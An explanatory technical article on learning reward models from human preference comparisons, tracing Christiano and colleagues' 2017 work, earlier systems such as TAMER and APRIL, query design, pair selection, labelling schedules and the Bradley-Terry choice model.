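# Learning a reward model from human preferences to train a reinforcement learning agent

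## The problem and the method in outline

Learning a reward model from human preferences is a way to train an agent on a task whose goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. People compare pairs of examples of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the network scores highly. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is best known today for its use in language models. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind that tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games.

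One of the things they taught a simulated robot was a backflip. The robot is a simple one: Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the reference page for the simulation, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. Almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. It is much harder to write down, in terms of joint angles and velocities, a quantity that is large for good backflips and small for everything else. The team tried it both ways, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the result. Teaching by comparison took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time. Writing a formula took two hours, and the flip that came out of it was "a lot less elegant". In ordinary notation the formula is

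$$r = -\omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p - 0.05\,v).$$

Gymnasium lists what the simulator's numbers stand for. In the formula, ω is the torso's angular velocity, signed so that −ω is large when the robot rolls backwards, h is the torso's height, and v is its horizontal velocity. The remaining term, p, adds up torque times angular velocity over the three joints, so it is roughly the power that the motors put in. The formula therefore mainly rewards the robot for spinning backwards fast, with extra reward for doing so high off the ground, with its joints driving hard, while it drifts backwards. Each of these is a guess about what tends to accompany a backflip. The formula has no term for completing the turn or landing on the foot, and someone had to choose the three coefficients.

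This comparison of two backflips is an anecdote, not an experiment. It covers one behaviour and one attempt at a reward formula, and the people who judged which flip was more elegant had also built the method that produced the better one. A more patient engineer might have written a better formula. Still, the case illustrates the difficulty of turning what people know about how a backflip looks into a form that a learning algorithm can use.

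### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, receiving an observation at each step and responding with an action. For the Hopper, the observation is a list of eleven numbers (positions, angles, velocities) and the action is three numbers, the torques at the joints. In an Atari game, the observation is the last few frames of the screen and the action is a move of the joystick. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the 2017 work, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

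In the standard setting the environment also hands back a number after every step, the reward, such as the points just scored in a game. The agent's aim is to maximise not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, one run of the task from beginning to end. Most algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, so that the quantity they maximise is

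$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1 (Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots). The distinction between reward and return matters a good deal in what follows. A Hopper has to crouch before it can jump, and under the backflip formula a motionless crouch earns nothing at all. The agent can learn to crouch anyway, because crouching leads to steps that do earn something. Nobody tells it which action was correct; the algorithm tries actions, partly at random, and makes those that led to higher returns more probable.

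Reinforcement learning requires a reward. Video games already provide one in the score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where someone would have to define a reward that can be computed from the robot's sensors. They warn that a simple formula that only approximates the task will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula without being what anyone wanted.

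A person could in principle provide the rewards directly, but would have too much behavior to score. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps per second of play, or more than 900 hours for a single run of a single game. A person scoring all of it in real time would need over five months of forty-hour weeks, and the simulation, which can run much faster than real time, would be idle for most of that period.

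With a learned reward model, a person only has to judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour. A network learns to predict those judgements and then supplies a reward at every step, including steps nobody has watched. In the backflip example, the person compared 900 pairs of clips, each lasting a second and a half, which make at most 45 minutes of footage. OpenAI puts the agent's total experience at about 70 hours, so the person saw around 1% of what the agent did. The drawback is that the agent maximises a prediction of human approval rather than the approval itself, so the prediction also has to be accurate for behaviour that no one has labelled.

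### Three processes and what passes between them

Christiano and colleagues maintain two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, which they call the reward predictor, takes an observation and an action and outputs a number that replaces the environment's own reward. Three processes update the networks.

In one process, the agent follows its current policy, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. The algorithm receives a number after each step, as it would with any other reward function.

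Another process cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater two at a time. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie, or declines to compare them.

The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. This is supervised learning, which adjusts a network to match examples whose correct output is known. Here the known output is the rater's choice, so the fitting pushes the model towards giving the chosen clip a higher total reward.

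The agent acts and sends recordings of its behaviour to a second process, which asks a human rater questions about them. A third process fits the reward model to the rater's answers and sends the updated weights back to the agent. None of the processes waits for the others to finish. The rater doesn't need to know what rewards the model predicts or how the agent learns, and the rater's answers affect the agent only through the reward model.

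Training the backflip might go like this. At the start, the policy is a network with random weights, and the Hopper flails. Neither clip will contain a flip, so the rater chooses the one that comes closer, perhaps because the torso tips backwards. After a number of these answers, the reward model assigns more reward to tipping backwards, and the agent does it more. Later clips contain half-turns and bad landings, and the rater can begin to prefer attempts that go all the way round. The reward model could not have learned much about landings from the early answers, because there were no landings to compare.

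The 2017 paper is precise about what the procedure is supposed to achieve. Suppose that a reward function *r* generates the rater's preferences, meaning that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t),$$

where *o* and *a* are the observations and actions in each clip. Then the agent ought to earn a high return according to *r*, ideally almost as high as an agent trained on *r* itself. This gives a numerical test on benchmark tasks, where the experimenters know *r*, hide it from the agent and use it only for scoring. For the backflip there is no *r* to consult. The experimenters stated the goal in words, had a person judge clips with that goal in mind, and published videos of the outcome. Tasks without a known reward are the ones for which the method exists, so the numerical evidence comes from tasks that did not need it.

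The method's two "stages", as people often call them, are two kinds of learning: learning the reward and learning the behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own short account of the work, stresses that the system learns the goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it, but describes the two processes as running in parallel. In 2017 the reward model was still changing while the agent trained on it, and the next round of questions used clips of the agent's latest behaviour. Finishing the reward model before training the agent is also possible, but it is a different procedure and works much worse on some tasks.

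### Why not demonstrations

There is an older answer to the problem of the missing reward, which is to show the agent what to do. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of such methods, distinguish two ways of using a demonstration. In behavioural cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning, a person performs the task, the system records which action the person took in each state, and supervised learning trains a policy to do the same. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a detour. It asks what reward function the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, estimates that function, and trains a policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. (Zhang and colleagues count both as imitation learning; other authors, Christiano and colleagues among them, reserve that name for direct copying.)

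Learning from preferences resembles inverse reinforcement learning in that both recover a reward function from human evidence and then optimise it. But inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can do the task, while a comparison only needs someone who can recognise when it has been done better. People can often judge tasks they cannot do. Nobody has a body like the Hopper's, for example, and Christiano and colleagues name robots with many joints and a non-human shape as the typical case in which demonstration fails. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already mentioned agents with more moving parts than a simple interface can control, and tasks that only an expert could demonstrate, such as piloting a simulated helicopter. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered robot swarms, where the desired behaviour belongs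 to the swarm as a whole and it is unclear what each robot should do to produce it.

A good demonstration, when one is available, carries a great deal of information. Akrour and colleagues compared learning from demonstrations with learning from preferences on two small simulated problems, using a program as the expert. On a model of cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose, inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second iteration, while their preference-based method needed about 15 rankings to match it. On the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, inverse reinforcement learning took 7 iterations and the preference-based method again needed about 15 rankings. An optimal demonstration provides at once information that preferences provide one bit at a time. Preferences are useful because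 a person can supply them when a demonstration is out of reach, rather than because they are more efficient, and on these two problems the method needed only a small number of them.

A policy trained on a person's judgements may be able to surpass that person's own skill, which a policy that copies the person has no obvious way to do. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on deep TAMER, a descendant of Knox and Stone's method, in which the agent became better at the task than the people who had trained it.

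### The predecessors

Few of the individual parts of the 2017 training loop were new, as its authors acknowledge. The earlier papers are worth reading, partly because summaries of the 2017 work tend to credit it with things others had already done.

Knox and Stone's 2009 system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), already learned a model of human judgement. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Supervised learning fitted a model Ĥ(*s*, *a*) of the feedback to be expected for action *a* in state *s*, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER did not add up predicted feedback over time to estimate a return. Knox and Stone argued that this was unnecessary because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term consequences when approving of it, so the feedback labels the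 action directly. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one and makes learning very fast. In the falling-block game Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best autonomous methods of the day had learned nothing after 500 games, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. The gap in eventual performance suggests a limitation of depending on the trainer to foresee what an action will lead to. The model was also linear and used features that the designers had prepared.

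In those experiments, nine people taught Tetris and nineteen taught mountain car. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program.

Akrour and colleagues replaced the approval key with a ranking. In APRIL, the agent demonstrates a complete run of the task, the expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and searches for a new policy to show. The system groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time spent in each cluster. It learns one weight per cluster from the rankings and scores a run by the weighted sum of its fractions. In effect, each kind of moment receives a fixed reward, and a run's value is the average of those rewards over time. To choose the next policy, APRIL considers both answers the expert could give, estimates the utility of the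 preferred run in each case, and looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. The policies were small neural networks with 37 or 397 weights. A program emulated the expert, so no human took part.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the same group's follow-up, added an explicit model of the user's mistakes and a test on a real robot. A Nao humanoid learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 interactions when the problem had 13 states and after 24 interactions when it had 20 states. The paper also ranks training methods by how much they demand of the person, from most to least: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and comparing two attempts. It acknowledges a weakness of APRIL, which is that an expert who has to watch long demonstrations is more likely to misrank them.

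Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had already asked for comparisons between short snippets of behaviour, just ten steps long in some tasks, reasoning that people find these easier to assess. The rest of their method looks quite different from the 2017 one. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the snippet that resembles it more. They used the answers to compute a probability distribution over possible target policies, then adopted the most probable one, without any reinforcement learning. Both snippets had to begin in the same state, which requires a simulator that can be set to any state and some prior idea of which states are worth starting from. Here too, the features were made by hand and the expert was a program.

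### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues, and that the way they ask for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They claim that their main contribution is scale, which involves several changes.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. In the Atari games, the reward model worked from the screen's pixels, without a predefined list of relevant features. The paper describes the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded, which is a little unfair to APRIL, because its features were clusters computed from the robot's own data without any knowledge of the task. The more important restriction was that the score had to be a weighted sum of those features. The advance is clearer for Atari than for the robots, because the true rewards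 in the robot tasks were all simple quadratic functions of the inputs, and the paper acknowledges that a simpler reward model could have learned them.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", human raters compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole runs. Wilson and colleagues had already used short clips, but Akrour and colleagues had not. With short clips, the experiments gathered, by the paper's estimate, about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's for less than ten times the human time. The two clips also no longer have to start from the same state. This makes them harder to compare, since one may look better only because it began in a better position, but it allows clips to be taken from whatever the agent is doing.

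The raters in most of the benchmark experiments were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and brief notes on what to prefer. In the preference-comparison papers discussed above, a program had played the expert in nearly every experiment. TAMER had used lay trainers eight years earlier, but on far simpler tasks. According to the paper, its authors made the 900 backflip comparisons themselves, so the backflip is not evidence about non-expert raters, although Leike and colleagues mention it alongside feedback from non-experts.

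## What to ask the rater, and when

Someone watching an agent can press a button when it does something good, give each attempt a mark out of ten, or say which of two attempts was better. A reward model can learn to predict any of these responses. They differ in how consistently people can give them and in what a learning algorithm can safely infer from them.

### Button presses

TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2009 system, learns from a trainer's key presses. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), its model learns to predict the trainer's feedback, scored as 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for neutral feedback. Presses arrive late because the trainer has to see an action before reacting to it, and by then the agent has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore uses a separate module to trace each press back to the behaviour that prompted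 it.

Deep TAMER replaces the original linear model with a deep network. Arakawa and colleagues explain in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) that it handles the delay by matching each press to several recent pairs of state and action. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Garrett Warnell and colleagues had nine people use the system to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling. Each trainer played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. By the end, all nine agents scored at least as well as their trainers had. That is a good result for fifteen minutes of training, but the trainer has to watch throughout, and the agent learns only during the session. Christiano and colleagues point out that TAMER was used on tasks where an agent can find a good policy fairly quickly.

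A key press is also ambiguous in a way that better timing cannot fix, because trainers judge a movement against what the agent usually does, and that changes during training. Suppose people teach the Hopper to do a backflip by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Most would approve of a half-turn that ends in a fall in the first few minutes, when it is progress, but disapprove of the same half-turn an hour later, when it is a lapse.

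Algorithms differ in what they take a press to mean, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey. Advise, a method from 2013, treats it as a fallible label saying that the action was right or wrong. If trainers label correctly with probability *C*, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones in some state, the agent takes that action with probability

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

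With *C* = 0.8, a single label gives a probability of 0.8, and three that agree give about 0.98. TAMER treats a press as a reward, a fixed property of the state and action that doesn't depend on how good the agent has become. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats it as an estimate of the action's advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

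Here *Q* is the agent's expected return if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π, and *V* is its expected return if it follows π from *s*. As the policy improves, *V* rises, and the advantage of the same good action falls to zero or below. This fits how trainers behave, including their tendency to praise an action less once the agent does it reliably.

If people judge like this, a model fitted to an hour of presses will average the early approval of the half-turn with the later disapproval and rate half-turns as neutral. COACH avoids this because it needs no reward model and instead puts each press directly into the policy update, in place of the advantage. However, the agent learns only while someone is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues consider infeasible for Atari games that take thousands of hours of experience. MacGlashan's team also ran several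 of these algorithms on simulated feedback. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team found that whether an algorithm converges depends critically on whether the feedback is of the kind it assumes, and the kind people give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions.

### Scores and comparisons

Comparisons avoid much of this problem. Suppose a rater privately values a clip at *aR* + *b*, where *R* is the total reward the clip deserves, *b* depends on what the rater has come to expect of the agent, and *a* is a positive number that depends on how widely the rater spreads the scores. A score depends on this whole value, so it changes whenever *a* or *b* does. A comparison depends only on which of two clips has the higher value, so *a* and *b* don't affect it if they are the same for both clips. A rater whose standards rise during the session can therefore still give consistent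 comparisons. This argument does not cover a rater who starts to care about different things, such as landings once the agent can turn over.

Christiano and colleagues give a more practical reason for their choice. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots and for new behaviours like the backflip. They report this as an observation, without measurements of rater consistency. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) make the same case in *PEBBLE*, a later version of the method that aims to need fewer labels. They say people struggle to score behaviour reliably and find relative judgements easier.

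A comparison carries little information, however. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the direct successor to the 2017 paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that an hour of a person's comparisons yields a few hundred bits. Comparisons are particularly bad at conveying how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, and the label is the same in both cases. The reward model can only learn the difference if the training pairs happen to include something in between, such as a clip worth 50 that beats the 11 and loses to the 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, where the player can shoot enemies or bring divers to the surface, Ibarz and colleagues found that the labels failed to convey how much more the divers were worth.

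### The rater's screen and the instructions

The contractors in the 2017 experiments answered each query with the arrow keys. Left and right chose a clip, up declared a tie, and down meant "can't tell". The system stores each answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and μ divides one unit of preference between them. A choice of the first clip gives μ = (1, 0), a choice of the second gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (½, ½). If the rater can't tell, the system discards the pair. The last two answers may feel similar to the rater, but the reward model trains only on the tie, as evidence that the two clips deserve about the same total reward.

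The rater and the reward model sometimes receive different information. In the robot tasks, the rater watches a video, while the model receives a list of numbers describing the body's position and motion. The standard versions of these tasks also penalise large torques at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the true reward, reasoning that raters could not have a preference about torque because they cannot see it.

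The appendix to their paper reproduces the written instructions. These tell raters to look at the clips and "select the one in which better things happen", with a line or two for each task explaining what counts as better. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, the first priority is standing upright, and failing that, having the centre of the body as high as possible. If both robots are upright, or neither is, the one moving faster to the right wins. For Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing the colour of as many blocks as possible is good, and jumping off the side or running into enemies is very bad. The Atari raters also had to play the game for five minutes before rating, because people who don't know a game often cannot tell from short clips what it is about.

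These notes contain a good deal of reward design, written in English instead of code. For the Reacher, a robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target, the instructions say that being near the target for part of the clip and far from it for the rest is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. This determines part of the reward function's shape, because the penalty has to grow faster than the distance. The Ant rule puts posture before progress, although the point of the task is to run. Writing down what to prefer may be much easier than writing a formula, but someone still has to do it, and their choices affect what the agent learns.

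In every task, the rater should judge only what the clip shows, ignoring whether one agent has more lives left or has reached a later level. If the agent died before the clip began, the rater should treat the clip as average play, but a clip that shows even a frame of the death is definitely bad.

The rule that raters should judge only what happens in the clips makes sense given how the algorithm uses their answers. The reward model is trained to predict each label from the steps inside the two clips, so if a rater gives credit for something that happened earlier, the model learns to reward whatever is in the clip instead. If a rater gives a promising position credit for what may come of it, that promise is counted twice, once when the agent reaches the position and again when the good outcome arrives, because the reinforcement learning algorithm already adds up future rewards. The same rule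 would be wrong for TAMER, where the trainer's feedback has to account for long-term consequences.

### The ablation study: comparisons against scores

An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a system at a time and measures what happens to its performance. Christiano and colleagues ran one on both sets of tasks, using synthetic labels: a program computed the true reward of each clip and preferred the higher. They gave each robot agent 700 labels and averaged over 5 runs, and gave each Atari agent 5,500 labels and averaged over 3 runs, with minor exceptions. They tested six changes:

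- choosing the pairs at random instead of by the reward models' disagreement;
- training a single reward model instead of an ensemble, which also means choosing pairs at random;
- collecting all the labels at the start of training;
- dropping one of the two safeguards against overfitting, a penalty on large weights, and keeping only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
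- shortening the clips to a single time step (robots only);
- replacing the comparisons with scores, where the score is the exact total reward of a clip and the model learns to predict it by minimising the squared error.

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores that a program gave without error. This removed the usual complaint about scores, which is that people give them inconsistently. Scores also contain more information than comparisons, because anyone who has the scores of two clips can work out which is better. Comparisons nevertheless worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes the totals hard for a network to predict, and that predicting only which total is larger is easier. In the Atari experiments they cut all rewards off at −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to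 predict only their sign. Scores and comparisons then gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better.

The study's support for comparisons is therefore limited to cases where rewards vary in size. No people took part, so the study cannot test the claim that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

### How long a clip should be

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task), and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds (25 steps). In the ablation study, single steps did much worse than clips, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single steps. They ran this test only on the robots because their Atari reward model takes four consecutive frames as input, so a single frame would not be enough. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues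 found the same on Quadruped, another simulated four-legged robot. They think longer clips provide more context. But a program supplied the labels in both tests, and it doesn't need context to compare clips, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than longer clips being easier to judge.

Christiano and colleagues report that longer clips helped significantly more per clip and significantly less per frame. Both effects follow from getting one answer per pair of clips, however long the clips are. Two random frames from a game usually show nothing important. Two clips of 25 steps are much more likely to include a shot or a crash, so the answer is more likely to be informative. The frequency of ties supports this explanation. In games where points are rare, two clips often earn nothing, and the program has to report a tie. But ties never made up a large majority of the labels,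 because the program compared clips rather than single states.

Comparing clips gives less information per frame than comparing single steps because each label covers only the clips' total rewards. A label on two 25-step clips shows which clip has the larger sum, but not which steps made the difference. The reward model has to learn that from many overlapping labels. Comparing the same 50 steps in single-step pairs would remove this ambiguity, but it would take 25 answers instead of one.

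The rater's time is the scarce resource, so it matters how long each answer takes. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so shortening them further saved almost no time. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length, while each frame was less useful. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clip for which that proportion held. The right length depends on the task. Q\*bert may have needed longer clips, since the paper mentions that short clips of that game can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

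### Which pairs to show

The simplest way to pick the pairs is at random. Christiano and colleagues tried to do better by asking about pairs on which their reward models disagreed. They trained an ensemble of three models, each on a different resample of the labels, so that the models tend to agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the rater will see.
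2. Have each of the three models predict, for every pair, the probability that the rater will prefer the first clip.
3. Compute the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. Show the rater the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

If the predictions for a pair are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the variance is zero, and the answer would probably confirm what the models already predict. If the predictions for another pair are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is about 0.11. At least one model is badly wrong about this pair, and an answer will help to correct it. A pair with predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also has zero variance, because the models agree that both answers are equally likely. Entropy selection would choose that pair, because it uses a single model and selects the pairs with predictions closest to one half, where the prediction is least certain.

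It is unclear whether choosing clips by ensemble disagreement is worth the effort. In their 2017 ablations, Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than random choice on some tasks, and they call the method a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues found that, on nine Atari games, it did not improve on random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped the ensemble and picked clips at random.

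The robot experiments are more encouraging. PEBBLE compared random, disagreement and entropy selection over ten runs per task. Both uncertainty methods beat random selection on Quadruped but brought no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah, which are easier to control. With a simulated robot arm, there was little difference on closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty methods generally did better on harder tasks. The Walker and Cheetah agents had 1,400 labels each, which may be enough to train the reward model on easy tasks even when the pairs are chosen at random.

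*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, also tested coverage selection, which ignores the models' uncertainty and looks for variety. It represents each pair as the states in its two clips, joined into one list of numbers, and chooses a set of pairs such that every candidate is close to at least one chosen pair. *B-Pref* compared six methods: random choice, disagreement, entropy, coverage and two hybrids that shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a varied set from the shortlist. Disagreement and entropy performed best, while coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. The comparison used only Quadruped, the task on which uncertainty had already helped in PEBBLE, so it provides little evidence about whether the advantage extends to other tasks.

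In one set of runs in B-Pref, the simulated teacher declared a tie whenever two clips earned nearly the same reward. The uncertainty methods received more ties, and so fewer clear verdicts, than the other methods, yet their agents earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues think this is because uncertain pairs are so informative to the reward model. Even a tie provides information, because a model that predicted a clear winner has to change.

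Disagreement is only a stand-in for what the experimenters want, which is a better agent. Three reward models may disagree strongly about which of two ways of falling over is worse, and the answer will make no difference to an agent that is about to stop falling over. The ideal criterion is the expected value of information: how much better the agent is likely to become if the rater answers this question. Let *J*(*D*) stand for the return of an agent trained with the set of labels *D*. The value of a query *q* is then

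$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\, J\big(D \cup \{(q, y)\}\big) - J(D),$$

where *y* runs over the possible answers and *P*(*y* | *q*) is the probability of each one. To compute this for one pair, the system would have to suppose that the rater prefers the first clip, refit the reward model, train the agent on it and measure its behaviour, and then do the same for the opposite answer. Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable because it involves an average over all the behaviour that the updated policy might produce. Some arithmetic shows the scale of the problem. Training one Atari agent took about a day in 2017. Taken literally, with two possible answers and ten candidate pairs, choosing a single question would use twenty days of computing. APRIL, the earlier system from Akrour's group, could afford to approximate this quantity because it scored a run by a simple weighted sum and asked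 very few questions.

Recent methods include parts of the ideal that disagreement leaves out. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual methods ignore reward, so they choose pairs that combine high uncertainty with high *predicted* reward. The agent is about to pursue the behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so mistakes there matter most. They also rank candidate pairs from the agent's whole stored history, whereas the 2017 procedure considers only a random batch. They tested their selection rule on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, and on the harder tasks it did consistently better than disagreement and entropy.

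When Nabail and colleagues switched off only the rule, the average success rate over training fell from 76.1% to 69.3%. All ten tasks got worse, but more than a third of the total loss came from one, Sweep Into, where success dropped from 36.4% to 11.2%. These ablations use five runs per task, and success rates on the harder tasks vary a lot from run to run, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

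A batch of the pairs with the highest variance may contain only variations on one unfamiliar movement, so the first answer would make most of the others redundant. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose each batch by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for finding the set of measurements that together narrow down an unknown quantity the most. Several raters can then answer the questions in a batch at the same time. The method has mathematical guarantees on the agent's performance, which the ensemble method lacks, and in the paper's experiments it was competitive with agents that received the reward directly.

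All of these methods estimate what the reward model would gain from an answer and assume that the rater can give one. The programs that supplied the labels in PEBBLE, B-Pref and UBP2 could compare any two clips, but *SENIOR* (2025) argues that uncertainty methods often select pairs that people cannot confidently judge, such as clips in which the robot hardly moves. Its selection rule favours clips with plenty of motion, and among those it prefers pairs whose movements go in clearly different directions. A selection method could outperform the others in every test with synthetic labels and still work badly with a human rater, because the pairs that the reward models are uncertain about may also be hard for the rater to judge.

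### When to ask

The remaining choice is how to spread the questions over the training run. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues collect 500 labels before the agent starts to learn, using clips of a policy with random weights. After that, labels arrive at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{T+5},$$

where *T* is the amount of training so far, in millions of steps. If *c* is the rate at the start, the number of labels collected by time *T* is

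$$c\int_0^T \frac{5}{t+5}\,dt = 5c\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{5}\right).$$

A full run lasts 50 million steps, which gives a total of 5*c* ln 11 labels. Half of them have arrived when 1 + *T*/5 equals the square root of 11, at about 11.6 million steps. So half of the labels fall in just under the first quarter of the run, and the other half are spread over the remaining 38 million steps.

Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula and report collecting 500 labels before training and 6,300 during it under their full schedule. The formula implies a rate of about 525 labels per million steps at the beginning of training and 48 at the end. The last ten million steps still add more than 500 labels, about as many as the team collected before training. The schedule for the robots uses the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million, so the rate falls sooner, and a quarter of all the labels come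 from the untrained policy.

Researchers ask so much so early because the agent acts on the reward model from its first step. An untrained model outputs arbitrary numbers, and an agent that pursues them may settle into a bad policy and never escape it. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues also trained the Atari reward model on the initial labels for 200 passes before the agent began learning. But the earliest questions are among the worst, because clips of a random policy look much alike and are hard to judge. Both Ibarz and colleagues and the PEBBLE team complain that a rater can convey little through them.

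The rater labels clips throughout training because the agent keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained, such as the Hopper's first landings. On some tasks, agents fail badly when labeling stops early.

Within those limits, the exact schedule may not matter much. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of spreading the same number of synthetic labels: a constant rate, a falling rate that doubled the size of the first batch, and a rising rate that halved it. Over ten runs per task, they saw no big gain from either changing rate in most environments. Their agents first explored without any reward, so even the earliest clips showed varied behaviour. That might explain why extra early labels helped less than the 2017 reasoning would suggest.

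When people provide the labels, any schedule is approximate. Ibarz and colleagues had human raters label clips about every six hours, during which the agent completed more than a million steps. When a program provided the labels instead, it did so every 100,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used contractors who worked at uneven rates, and they attribute one Hopper agent's irregular learning curve to a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

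## Fitting the reward model to the comparisons

A rater compares two whole clips, but the agent needs a reward after every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore use a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model predicts the rater's answer from the rewards of the individual steps, and training adjusts those rewards until the predictions fit the answers.

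### From step rewards to a choice

Let $\hat r(o, a)$ be the reward model's output for a single step with observation *o* and action *a*. The hat marks it as an estimate, as opposed to the true reward *r*. The predicted value of a clip is the sum of the outputs over its *k* steps:

$$\hat R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t), \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

Bradley and Terry's model gives each competitor a positive strength and assumes that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Rewards can be negative, so a clip's sum cannot serve as its strength directly, but the exponential of the sum can. This gives

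$$\hat P = \frac{\exp \hat R_1}{\exp \hat R_1 + \exp \hat R_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)\big)},$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1. The right-hand side, known as the logistic function, comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp \hat R_1$. It depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

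The formula can also be interpreted as a model of noisy judgment. Suppose the rater perceives the difference in value between the clips with a random error added, and picks clip 1 whenever the perceived difference is positive. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) with scale *s*, the probability of picking clip 1 is the logistic function of $(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)/s$. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case *s* = 1, an assumption that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit. Setting *s* = 1 fixes the unit of reward.

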